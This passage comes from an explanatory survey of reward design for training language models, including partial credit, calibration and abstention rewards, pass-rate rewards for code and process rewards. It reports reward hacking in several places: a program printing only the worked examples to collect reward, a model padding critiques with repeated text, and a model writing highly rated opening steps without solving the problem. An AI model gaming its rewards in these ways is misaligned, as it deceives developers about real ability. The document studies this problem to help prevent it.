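| Easily checked | Easily checked | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easily checked | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easily checked | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

Simply mixing the two signals worked much worse than HERO. With three weightings, a mixed reward reached 55.9% to 58.7% on the easily checked tests, about the same as the checker alone. Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking the wrong answers. Ranking them while giving all correct answers the same score raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check problems.

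The experiments were small, and some of the comparisons gave HERO an advantage. Tao and colleagues picked the hard-to-check training problems because the checker had rejected a model's answers to them, so training with the checker alone was bound to go badly. The scores for the reward model alone presumably come from before any collapse. With a weaker starting model, HERO had the best averages, but after training on easily checked problems it came last on one hard-to-check test, with 28.4% against 31.6% for the checker.

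HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues credit this with a further 1.2 points on the easily checked tests. But dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would cancel the weight. Their program may skip the division or apply the weight after it; otherwise, the gain has another cause.

Another option is a model judge that compares the answer with a reference answer. Su, Yu and colleagues used one in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026) to grade short free-form answers to college exam questions in 48 subjects, including law and medicine. The judge writes 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under all-or-nothing grading, that digit is the reward. Under soft scoring, the reward is the judge's probability of writing 1, divided by its combined probability of writing 1 or 0.

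Soft scoring did better in all six comparisons, which covered two judges and three training algorithms, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The largest gain was with GRPO, where accuracy rose from 25.0% to 30.3%. An exact-match rule did worst with every algorithm. In a separate test, increasing the data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions lowered accuracy with the exact-match rule from 26.2% to 16.9%, but raised it from 30.8% to 35.0% with soft scores from a judge.

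However, a soft score of 0.5 means the judge is unsure, not that the answer is half right. A competent judge would be nearly certain that −3 and 1/2 are the wrong roots, so the sign slip would score close to 0, and a vague answer might score higher.

The gains are also weak evidence for partial credit, because the all-or-nothing reward in this experiment was a single random draw from the judge's probabilities. If the judge assigned an answer a 70% probability of being correct, that reward would be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while the soft score would always be 0.7. Both rewards have the same average, so soft scoring may have helped mainly by removing noise.

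Soft scores can also fail badly if the judge's probabilities are poor. With an untuned 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy fell from 15.0% to 10.9% under one algorithm and to 0.3% under another. Su and colleagues explain that small models often give correct answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdicts would be right. With the same judge, the policy reached 27.1% under GRPO, perhaps because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Su and colleagues also trained a judge of the same size on 160,000 verdicts from a larger model, and with it the policy reached 30.0% to 31.2% under all three algorithms.

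### The best answer for a model that is unsure

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to the answer 10, 0.3 to 20 and 0.3 to 30. The measure of closeness determines which answer earns the most credit on average.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 9 | 150 |
| 19 | 0 | 7.2 | 69 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 7 | 70 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 11 | 190 |

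If only an exact match earns reward, the model should answer 10. If the reward falls in proportion to the distance from the right answer, it should answer 20. If the reward falls with the square of that distance, it should answer 19, even though it assigns 19 zero probability of being right.

Gneiting sets out which answer each scoring rule favors. Squared distance favors the mean of the forecaster's beliefs, which is 19 here. Plain distance favors the median, the value with half of the probability on either side. A score that gives full marks for any answer within a fixed tolerance of the truth favors the value with the most probability within that tolerance of it. In this example, a tolerance of 5 makes 15 the best answer because it gets full marks if the truth is 10 or 20, though it too is certain to be wrong.

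None of these scores is faulty in itself. Gneiting argues that problems arise when people ask for a "best" forecast without saying what "best" means, and that they should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean. A compromise between the candidate answers, such as 19, may be exactly what a business needs from a sales forecast, but it has no value when the question asks for the number of people on a committee or a root of an equation.

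In training, a model that practices a single question often enough can learn the right answer under any of these rewards. But when many questions leave it with the same doubts, hedging by answering with the average earns the most reward under squared distance, and the model can carry this habit over to new questions.

Rewarding an exact answer clearly more than a near miss weakens the incentive to hedge. Suppose a model thinks the right answer is 10 with 40% probability, and 20 or 30 with 30% probability each. An exact answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns partial credit that falls steadily from m for a tiny error to 0 for an error of 20. Answering 10 then earns 0.4 + 0.15m on average, and answering 20 earns 0.3 + 0.35m, so the most probable answer, 10, earns more as long as m is below 0.5. *PHYBench*'s formula gives 60% credit for the smallest errors, so it would still favor 20 in this example.

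### Credit for not answering

An unsure model can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that all-or-nothing grading discourages this. "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess might score a point, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's writers and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

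They also examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below a fair answer containing invented facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, made a similar case.

One proposal is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A mistake therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. Because the question states the threshold, the same model can answer more readily when the threshold is low and say "I don't know" more often when it is high.

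Kalai and colleagues note that such a penalty is equivalent to partial credit for abstaining. Adding t/(1 − t) to all three scores and then multiplying by 1 − t gives a correct answer 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Neither step changes the advantages that GRPO computes, so training is the same with either version.

Their analysis leaves out errors of different sizes, which they acknowledge by calling correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy. Credit for near misses changes the rule for when to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a near miss c, an abstention b and any other answer 0. If the model has a chance p of being right and a chance q of producing a near miss, answering pays when

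p + c × q > b

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. Without credit for near misses, the model should answer when it is at least 50% sure. If near misses earn 0.3 and every failed attempt is a near miss, it should answer when it is only 29% sure. Abstaining would have to earn 0.65 to bring the threshold back to 50%. If a near miss earns as much as an abstention, a model that can always produce a near miss gains nothing by abstaining. A developer who wants to discourage bluffing therefore has to set the rewards for near misses and abstentions together.

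Under GRPO, even a tiny reward b for abstaining can teach a model to give up on problems it has not yet solved, where it most needs to keep trying. In a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the size of b cancels out, as the size of a near-miss reward does.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a scoring rule that gave expressing uncertainty the same full score as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 28% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. Across all PopQA questions, its share of correct answers fell from at most 22% to about 18%, and its share of wrong answers fell from more than half to about 27%.

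By the rule above, a model that earns full marks for abstaining can never score higher by answering. Something other than this reward must have kept Qwen3-8B answering, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and longer training might have made it abstain more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested different rewards for "I don't know" across several models and data sets and found that moderate values can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

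### Scoring stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and also state how confident it is. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), scores an answer given with confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, as follows:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct
- −q² if it is wrong

The squared terms are the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. A confident correct answer earns close to 1, a confident wrong answer loses close to 1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence loses nothing. Partial credit for near misses scores a wrong answer by how close it came, whereas this method scores it only by how much doubt the model expressed.

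If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by honestly reporting its confidence as q = p. Since p² grows with p, it does best to give its most probable answer. In the example with three candidates, answering 10 with 40% confidence earns 0.16 on average, and answering 20 with 30% confidence earns 0.09. Answering 19 with no confidence earns 0, so hedging no longer gives the highest reward.

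Without the point for correctness, answering 19 with zero confidence would get a perfect Brier score every time, while answering 10 with honest confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only the accuracy of the stated confidence, have this weakness. They also show that some penalties for misplaced confidence fail even with the point for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the honest 10 would average −0.27, so answering 19 would again score better.

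Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions lacked information needed to answer them. They measured honesty with expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each band's confidence and its share of correct answers.

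| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, all-or-nothing | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, all-or-nothing | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Math | Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Math | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR made stated confidence much more reliable with little loss of accuracy. All-or-nothing training made calibration worse on the six other datasets, where the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. The comparison between RLCR and all-or-nothing training is somewhat uneven, because the model trained with all-or-nothing grading never practiced stating its confidence. But asking that model to analyze its uncertainty first only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement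 came from the reward.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the all-or-nothing model's answers were right, nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On the math problems, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than standard RLCR did. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and it requires running a second large model.

If a model states its confidence, the developer doesn't have to decide during training how much an abstention is worth. A hospital could ignore any answer below 90% confidence, and a quiz app could show every answer. This works only if the stated confidence is reliable on the questions users ask. On unfamiliar tasks, the model still had a calibration error of 0.21, meaning its confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, and Damani and colleagues found that it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory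 answers.

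## What happened when code was rewarded for passing some of its tests?

The share of tests a program passes can serve as a measure of how close it is to correct. A program that passes eight of its ten tests can receive a reward of 0.8, without having another model rate it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book, all-or-nothing grading is common for code, but some developers give credit in proportion to the tests passed. For example, *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) uses the pass rate on hidden tests to train models that revise their programs over several attempts.

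*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system, gave no extra reward for passing only some of the tests. A program scored −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1 if it passed them all, so passing eight of ten tests earned the same −0.3 as passing none. The scale still rewarded some progress, because CodeRL compared each program's score with that of the program the model wrote when it always chose the most probable next token. If that baseline program crashed, one that ran but failed a test scored 0.3 higher.

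### DeepCoder's case against partial credit

The 2025 DeepCoder project gave no partial credit. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program earned a reward only if it passed all 15 of a problem's hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says this keeps the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says the team avoided partial rewards because they could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing better at the intended task.

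Suppose a problem has 20 tests, and two of them are the worked examples in the problem statement. A program that only prints those two answers has a pass rate of 0.1. If the other seven programs in a GRPO group of eight pass nothing, the program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for passing all 20 tests. DeepCoder favors tests with long inputs, which also helps prevent this because worked examples are usually short.

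Agentica doesn't seem to have tested partial credit when training DeepCoder. Its model card, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, reports that first-try accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, but includes no partial-credit run for comparison. As with NousCoder-14B, the starting model already solved more than half of those problems, which suits all-or-nothing grading.

### The controlled comparison

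A year later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained the same models with each reward and kept all other settings the same. They used 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and sampled 16 programs per problem. With one model they also tried RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average for the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

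The table shows the percentage of 403 new problems that each model solved in one attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
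| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made almost no difference to first-try accuracy for two of the three models and lowered it for the third. With 16 attempts, the gap was only seven to nine problems out of 403, but partial credit did worse in all four comparisons. Partial credit may narrow the range of approaches a model tries, which would hurt most when the model gets many attempts.

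Partial credit sped up the start of training under GRPO, but the lead disappeared. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages of partly correct programs while full successes are rare. The DeepSeek model learned to solve nearly the same training problems with either reward. Both runs solved 2,650 problems, both failed on 774, and only one run solved each of another 97.

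The programs received enough different scores. Among the groups that gave any signal, 77.5% contained three or more distinct pass rates, and 47% of programs passed some but not all of their tests. Li and colleagues argue that the problem was the pass rate itself, which is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A slow brute-force program can pass every test with a small input but need a completely different method to pass the rest, while a program with the right method might fail every test because it prints one extra character. When no program in a group passes all its tests, the partly correct ones can also push the model in different directions, so that their effects largely cancel out.

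Two refinements didn't help the DeepSeek model either. Giving harder tests more weight produced first-try accuracy of 40.4%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 training steps, then all-or-nothing grading for the rest, produced 40.6%, the same as all-or-nothing grading throughout.

That second result differs from the one on the Manufactoria puzzles, where the same sequence let a model learn puzzles it had never solved. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both runs solved about 77% of the training problems at least once. Partial credit had little to add there because the model was already finding correct programs.

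### Giving hard tests more weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, agree that the plain pass rate is a poor reward but think better weights can fix it. They point out that most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of competitive programming tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five. A program can therefore beat its group's average mostly by passing a few more easy tests than the others.

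Their method, VeRPO, works in five steps.

1. For each test, find its pass rate, ρ (rho), the share of programs in the group that pass it.
2. Give the test a weight of exp(−αρ), so that harder tests count for more. They set α to 2.
3. Count how many tests have a similar pass rate, and divide the weight by that count.
4. Add up the weights of the tests a program passes, and subtract the group's average. This is the program's partial credit.
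5. Add a separate advantage for passing every test, again measured against the group's average.

The count in the third step is not a whole number. Each test in the suite, including the one being weighted, adds

exp(−(difference in pass rate)² / (2σ²))

which is 1 for a test with the same pass rate and almost 0 for one with a very different pass rate. In their examples, σ is half the standard deviation of the pass rates.

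Suppose eight of ten tests have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other two have a pass rate of 0.1. Each easy test has a weight of exp(−1.8), or 0.165, and each hard one has a weight of exp(−0.2), or 0.819. The standard deviation of the pass rates is 0.32, so σ is 0.16, and at this width the easy and hard tests don't affect each other's counts. Each easy weight is divided by 8 and each hard one by 2, giving 0.021 and 0.409. The eight easy tests together now count for as much as one did before.

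The next table shows what two programs would earn, as a share of the most they could get for partial credit.

| | Plain pass rate | Difficulty weights | Weights with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the eight easy tests | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Passes five easy tests and one hard one | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Group average | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

When the reward just counts the tests passed, the program that passes only the easy tests scores above average, so training makes it more likely, while the program that solved a hard case scores below average and becomes less likely. Weighting the tests by difficulty reverses this slightly, and the correction makes the gap much wider.

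When easy tests outnumber hard ones, weighting tests by difficulty isn't enough. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 0.95, and ten hard tests, each with a pass rate of 0.20. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. With difficulty weights, the first program still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85. After the correction, the second program scores higher, 0.41 to 0.14.

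*MiMo* (2025) uses a simpler way to stop easy tests from dominating. It sorts tests into groups by difficulty and gives each group a fixed number of points. This is based on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where each problem has subtasks of different difficulty. The soft scheme divides a group's points equally among its tests. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups, so a program that fails one easy test gets nothing for solving hard cases.

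### Did the weights help?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems with up to four attempts at each, showing the model the test results after every attempt. Under all-or-nothing grading, 60% to 70% of groups gave the model no signal to learn from. With VeRPO, that share stayed below 25% for most of training. The table gives accuracy for a single solution, which the model could again revise up to three times.

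| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | BigCodeBench-Hard | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, standard GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 | 43.3 | 91.2 |
| Plain pass rate only | 29.6 | 29.4 | 43.5 | 91.7 |
| Difficulty weights only | 30.3 | 35.2 | 41.6 | 91.5 |
| Corrected weights only | 31.1 | 37.6 | 45.2 | 92.3 |
| Plain pass rate and full success | 32.0 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 92.1 |
| Corrected weights and full success (VeRPO) | 33.1 | 40.4 | 45.7 | 93.1 |
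| Full success only, within VeRPO | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.3 | 91.6 |

On its own, the unweighted pass rate did worse than all-or-nothing grading on the two competitive programming benchmarks and slightly better on the other two. Adding a reward for full success to the unweighted pass rate beat standard GRPO on all four benchmarks.

The last row is VeRPO without partial credit, which scored 34.7 on Codeforces, compared with 31.6 for standard GRPO. About 3 points of VeRPO's 8.8-point gain there must therefore come from something other than partial credit. VeRPO also gives less reward for solutions that take more attempts, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Corrected partial credit accounts for the remaining 5.8 points. The plain pass rate adds only about 1 point to the same baseline, which is hard to distinguish from no gain and fits what Li and colleagues found.

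When Wang and colleagues gave the model one attempt per problem in training and testing, VeRPO beat all-or-nothing grading by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 when the model had several attempts. Li and colleagues also used single attempts, so the two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Partial credit may be more useful when a model can see which tests failed and try again.

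Li and colleagues' comparison tested difficulty weights but not this correction, which has not had an equally strict test. The evidence for the correction so far comes from its designers, though they repeated the main result with the smaller Qwen3-4B. That model's average accuracy was 55.9% with VeRPO and 52.3% with all-or-nothing grading.

### Credit before any test passes

If a model's programs fail every test, the pass rate is always zero and weighting the tests differently can't help. *SecureCodeRL* tries to address this by giving credit for valid syntax, running without a crash and printing something. In its benchmark of existing models, about 25% of failed programs printed no output and about 60% printed the wrong output.

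The results are weak. The experiment started from a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example solutions. Its programs had valid syntax on 45% of 20 test prompts and passed no tests. Two of the three reinforcement learning runs lowered the share with valid syntax, to 15% and 25%. The third, which continued from an earlier run, raised it to 60%, and its programs passed at least one test on one prompt. No run used the same setup with all-or-nothing grading, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of partial credit.

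In a follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) did make that comparison on 100 prompts. They trained a model first with all-or-nothing rewards and then with partial credit. The resulting model wrote valid programs for 63% of prompts and passed at least one test on 9%. A model trained only with all-or-nothing rewards did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

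This order is the opposite of the one that worked on the Manufactoria puzzles, and it's unclear why it should be better. Partial credit from the start produced valid syntax on only 27% of prompts, even though valid syntax is the first thing the reward gives credit for. A model that gets worse at something it is directly rewarded for probably has a training problem that the choice of reward can't explain.

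Even the best of these models was far from useful. Passing one test is much easier than passing all of them, so it fully solved at most 9% of problems. In *SecureCodeRL*'s benchmark, a related model with 6.7 billion parameters fully solved 14.3% of problems without this training. Milestone credit taught the small model to write programs that run, but neither experiment shows that it led to correct solutions.

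### Comparing patches when there are no tests to run

Real software is harder to grade than contest problems, because running a large project's tests takes a lot of computation and many projects are difficult to set up automatically. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided running code during training. They gave the model a bug report and the relevant files, then compared its patch (a set of edits to the code) with the one the human developers had adopted. The reward was the similarity of the two texts, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model's output was in the wrong format.

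After 1,600 steps of this training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, though with help from a system that generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to choose one. Given one attempt and the files to edit, it fixed 34.8%, compared with 5.4% for the original model. Much of that gain came from learning the output format, which the original got right only 12% of the time.

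A second run gives a better measure of what similarity added. In that run, a patch earned 1 if it matched the developers' patch exactly and 0 otherwise. The model learned the format about as well as the one rewarded for similarity, but it fixed fewer bugs. Its average reward was still near zero at the end of training because real patches are too varied for exact matches to occur often.

This is good evidence that a similarity score works better than an exact match, but only weak evidence about partial credit for passing some tests. An exact match is a much stricter standard than passing every test, since a different patch can fix the same bug. The similarity score can also mark down a patch that works, though less severely. If the right fix contains the line "if n <= limit:", Python's standard text comparison, which Wei and colleagues used, gives a score of 0.93 to "if n >= limit:", which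 does nearly the opposite. It gives 0.77 to "if not n > limit:", which has the same effect as the right line for ordinary numbers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage working alternatives.

Later projects had mixed results with text similarity. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve reasoning, while a trained reward model improved performance considerably but introduced more syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that text similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable. Scores from another model, asked whether two patches do the same thing, worked better and remained useful even when low.

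### When the tests are wrong or incomplete

A program can pass every test and still have a bug, because a test suite checks only some inputs. So far, such a program has counted as correct. Partial credit doesn't prevent this, because a program with a pass rate of 1 still gets full marks.

A small set of tests is much more likely to miss a bug. If a bug affects 5% of inputs and the tests are a random sample, ten tests will miss it 60% of the time and 104 tests will miss it about 0.5% of the time. The TACO problems that Wang and colleagues used have 104 tests on average, but 11% of them have ten or fewer. Random inputs may also miss the rare cases that break a program, such as an empty list.

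*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) uses a language model to write tests that are better at catching subtle bugs. On average, its tests raised both precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that are accepted) by 11 percentage points. In its training experiments, models improved much more from reinforcement learning when the tests were good. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds new tests from faulty programs so that the suite covers mistakes models make, but says that covering the full variety of faulty code remains unsolved.

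Adding tests makes it more likely that at least one has the wrong expected output. If 1% of tests are wrong, a suite of ten has about a 10% chance of containing a wrong test, and a suite of 104 has a 65% chance. Under all-or-nothing grading, a single wrong test gives every correct program zero. With the plain pass rate, a correct program that fails one test out of 104 still scores 0.99. This advantage of partial credit is unrelated to near misses. *Robust Code RL* likewise uses a graded reward to make training less sensitive to errors in its generated tests.

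VeRPO's weights could make a wrong test more harmful. Correct programs fail a wrong test, so its pass rate is likely to be low and its weight high. In the example with ten tests, each hard test carries 42% of the partial credit. If one of them were wrong, programs could earn that share by producing the wrong output it checks for. A wrong test that no program passes doesn't cause this problem, because it adds nothing to any program's score.

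When Luo, Tan and colleagues built DeepCoder, they found that flawed or missing tests in popular collections gave misleading rewards and made training unstable. So they kept only problems whose official solution passes every test. Wang and colleagues took their training problems from the same collection. This check filters out wrong tests, but it doesn't catch suites with too few tests.

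## Should credit go to the steps or to the final answer?

A test suite checks only what a finished program does, but a mathematical solution usually shows its working, so a grader can score the steps as well as the result. The two scores can differ, because a solver may reason well for most of the way and still get the wrong answer, or reason badly and get the right one.

The quadratic can be solved in four steps: choose the formula, calculate the 49 under the root sign, write (5 ± 7)/4 and give the roots. The table compares four solvers under four ways of scoring. The third solver writes −5 instead of +5, then makes a second sign error that cancels the first.

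| Solver | Final answer only | Share of steps before the first mistake | Worst step | Half for the share of steps, half for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right roots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sign slip, wrong roots | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two sign errors, right roots | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| No method, wrong roots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outcome reward gives a lucky right answer the same score as a sound solution, and a near miss the same score as an attempt with no method. A process reward based on the share of correct steps tells both pairs apart. If half the steps are correct, the near miss and the lucky answer each get half marks. Method marks in exams usually give the near miss partial credit but don't penalize the lucky answer, since many examiners accept a right answer as evidence of a right method.

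Some graders deliberately give no credit for the method. *$V_1$* (2026) allows its model judge to use the reasoning only to decide whether the final answer is trustworthy. The judge's ratings from 1 to 10, like soft scores, express only how sure it is that the answer is correct.

### What the first experiments found

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

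One version of the 70-billion-parameter model learned by imitating solutions that people had written. Another started from five worked examples and then learned from final answers alone. Each round of its training sampled 96 solutions per problem from the model, kept those with the right answer and trained the model to imitate them. The two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%, but the trace error rate was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second. In one solution with the right answer, the model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

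Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, and a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct. They used both to train the policy and to choose among its 96 solutions at the end.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
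| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last two rows are almost the same, so paying people to label steps brought no clear benefit here. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to detect bad steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

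The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters marked it wrong, and rise to 31.7% if one rater were enough.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model trained on these labels chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and taking the most common answer 61.3%.

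The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. The large process reward model supplied all the labels, and the small models differed only in whether they were trained on step labels or outcome labels. Those trained on step labels did better at every amount of data tested.

However, this experiment tested selection, not training by reward. The model that wrote the solutions did not change, whereas a policy in training will learn to produce more of any kind of step that the grader overrates. The experiment also counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was right, so it didn't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

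### Where step labels come from

Both groups asked people to find the first mistake in a solution. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step that contains false information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted every step before the first major mistake as correct, and that step and every later one as incorrect. This avoids deciding whether later steps deserve follow-through marks.

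Human labels are expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, leaving 1,560 solutions.

A cheaper method is to have a model continue from each step several times and label the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after the solver finds 49, that step scores 0.75. If only one of eight succeeds after the sign slip, that step scores 0.125. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this method needs many restarts from the same point, which is possible with text but usually not with a robot.

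The labels are noisy unless the program samples many continuations. With eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and the estimate for a step with a true success rate of 50% still has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The labels also don't directly measure whether a step is correct. A strong model may repair the sign slip, which gives the slip a high score, and a continuation whose errors cancel counts as a success.

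### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Each obvious rule for combining step scores into a reward can favor a useless answer. In the table, a grader gives invented scores of 0.9 to each sound step, 0.1 to the sign error and to the wrong roots that follow from it, and 0.95 to anything harmless. The last column shows progress, the change in the chance of success from the start of the solution to its end, assuming the model solves this problem 30% of the time.

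| Solution | Sum | Product | Worst step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in 4 steps | 3.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Correct, in 12 steps | 10.8 | 0.28 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Sign slip, in 4 steps | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sign slip after 10 harmless extra steps | 11.5 | 0.005 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.3 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, and here the padded wrong solution gets the highest score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case of this. A model learning to write critiques earned a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques and its responses became very long. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

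Multiplying the step scores penalizes length instead, so a careful solution written in twelve steps can score less than half as much as the same solution written in four. Using the lowest step score as the grade removes both effects, but it doesn't penalize a reply that attempts nothing, because that reply contains no bad step.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these rules in training. The sum rule gives each step its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The minimum rule gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and nothing to later steps. With the sum, training collapsed at about training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. The model had learned to write introductory thinking steps, which the grader rated highly, without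 going on to solve the problem. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and raised the average to 49.3.

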